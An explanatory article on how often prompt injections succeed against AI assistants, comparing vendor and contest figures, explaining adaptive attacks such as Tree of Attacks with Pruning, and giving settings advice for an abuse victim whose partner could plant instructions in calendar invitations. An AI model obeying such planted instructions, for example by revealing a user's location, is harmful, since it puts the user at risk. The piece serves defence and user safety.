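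Attacks succeeded more often against Astra in an outside test, which used 1,810 attacks from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one worked was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had a 0.21% chance of working, at least one of 15 would work only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's.

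A model's resistance to injections may also depend on its size or price. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, let through 2.87% of indirect injections. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, that is nearly 14 times Astra's rate. A person using an assistant may not know which model it uses.

For Claude, VentureBeat reports a figure from Anthropic that looks much worse. Before additional safeguards took effect, an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. VentureBeat warns against comparing this with a rate from a test of known attacks. Anthropic's test was harder, and publishing its result is more useful to the public than publishing a flattering number. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an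 external benchmark of indirect injection.

Google has published less. VentureBeat found that the launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to injection but gave no figure. SecurityWeek describes an older email test in which one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Gemini 4 is probably much better. PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on business tasks, as the only one known to have had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to stress that its attacks are unusually strong, but its claim also implies that other benchmarks had no success.

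| Model | Test | Success rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% per query |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| Claude browser agent | Adaptive attacker, before additional safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Gemini 2.5 | One adaptive attack, email scenario | 53.6% |

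Gray Swan also held a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, to 11.4% for the least resistant. The published summary doesn't separate injections from jailbreaks. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model, so the average rate per attempt doesn't show the large difference between skilled attackers and everyone else.

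None of these tests measured how often an assistant reveals its user's location. They also test different parts of a product. A model might follow an injected instruction in a lab test while the finished assistant blocks the resulting action, or it might do well in a vendor's tests and then be deployed in an app with overly broad permissions.

### Why a fixed test flatters the model

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance. The developer may have trained the model on similar ones, and the test can't adjust when an attack fails, as an adaptive attacker can. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attack SecurityWeek describes, a program generates many candidate injections, tries them on the model, drops the failures and develops the promising ones until one works. This doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal workings.

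Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise explains that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, so Google's researchers make their test attacks as strong as possible. The injection also has to work on many conversations that the attacker has never seen. Someone writing to Ruth would be in much the same position.

The best-known evidence on defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Milad Nasr of Anthropic presented at a conference in June 2026 (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations.

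Ruth's husband can't see what her assistant did with his first message, but he can open his own account with the same assistant, send himself messages until one works, and then send that one to her. Nassi and colleagues and SafeBreach developed their attacks on their own accounts in much the same way. The message could still fail if Ruth's settings differ from his.

### What a 1% success rate means

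A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% rate and 100 attempts:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 15 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 2.87% | 35% | 95% |

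Assuming that each attempt is independent probably overstates the attacker's chances. An assistant that ignores a planted sentence once is likely to ignore it again, so having it reread one invitation 100 times gives him far fewer than 100 independent attempts. He would have to keep changing the message, and Ruth would notice the strange invitations from her husband long before he had sent 100.

A low success rate is more worrying in mass attacks. If someone sent one message to a million people and all their assistants read it, a 1% success rate would mean the attack worked on 10,000 of them. Vendors therefore have good reason to keep reducing a rate that already looks small. Google describes a continuing programme in which its own specialists look for new attacks on Gemini in its email and office products.

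### Settings that a person at risk can change

Nassi and colleagues think that users shouldn't have to make up for a system's weaknesses, since most are not security experts and may not understand what they have allowed. Their advice to users is to leave on only the parts of the assistant that they need. For someone like Ruth, who has a particular person in mind, a few settings are worth the trouble:

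- **Connected apps.** Disconnecting the calendar and email from the assistant is the most effective change, because it removes both the way in and the information worth stealing. Ruth would have to open her calendar herself to see what is on today.
- **Notification access.** Android has a settings page that lists which apps can read notifications. If Ruth takes the assistant off the list, it can't read a planted message to her, or a real one while she is driving.
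- **Invitations.** Calendar's strictest setting is the one to choose, but it helps only if she also keeps the assistant out of her inbox.
- **Linked home devices.** Anything that opens, films or heats can be disconnected from the assistant and still work from its own app or a wall switch. She should also check who else is a member of the home, since another member's assistant can control the same devices.
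- **Saved information and scheduled tasks.** She can delete any fact or recurring task that she doesn't recognise. Her new town and her new doctor's name don't need to be there either.

Installing updates also helps, particularly for an assistant like OpenClaw that runs on the owner's computer. Google made many of its Gemini fixes on its own servers, so users didn't have to do anything.

These changes take perhaps half an hour, but they don't deal with a tracker in the car or a password someone else knows. A person with a controlling partner should usually check for those first, because partners are known to use them.

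### When an abuser may notice the change

Ordinary security advice can be dangerous for someone who lives with an abuser. If Ruth stops sharing her calendar, it disappears from her husband's screen. If she removes him from the home's list of members, he can no longer control the lights. He can tell from either change that she suspects something or is planning to leave.

In the United States, the Safety Net project of the National Network to End Domestic Violence advises victims to think about how the abuser may react before they cut off his access, because some abusers become more violent when they lose control. It recommends making a safety plan first, with a trained advocate if possible, and looking for help on a device that the abuser has never been able to use. In Britain, Refuge offers a Digital Break-Up Tool that takes people through separating their accounts and devices from a partner's.

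If Ruth's husband can open her account, he can probably read her conversations with the AI assistant, so he might find out if she asks it how to block him. She would be safer asking an advocate or searching on a library computer.

She should also save the evidence before she deletes anything or blocks the sender. A suspicious invitation shows who sent it and when, and blocking someone in Google Calendar removes the current event. Photographing the screen with a friend's phone gives her a copy that her husband can't reach. An investigator may want the original message too, because a photograph won't capture hidden text.

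Sometimes the safest choice is to leave a setting alone for a while. Safety Net suggests that people who think someone is watching their phone may want to keep using it for harmless things, so that the abuser sees nothing unusual. Ruth could go on putting dentist appointments in the shared calendar and use her sister's phone to arrange to see a solicitor.
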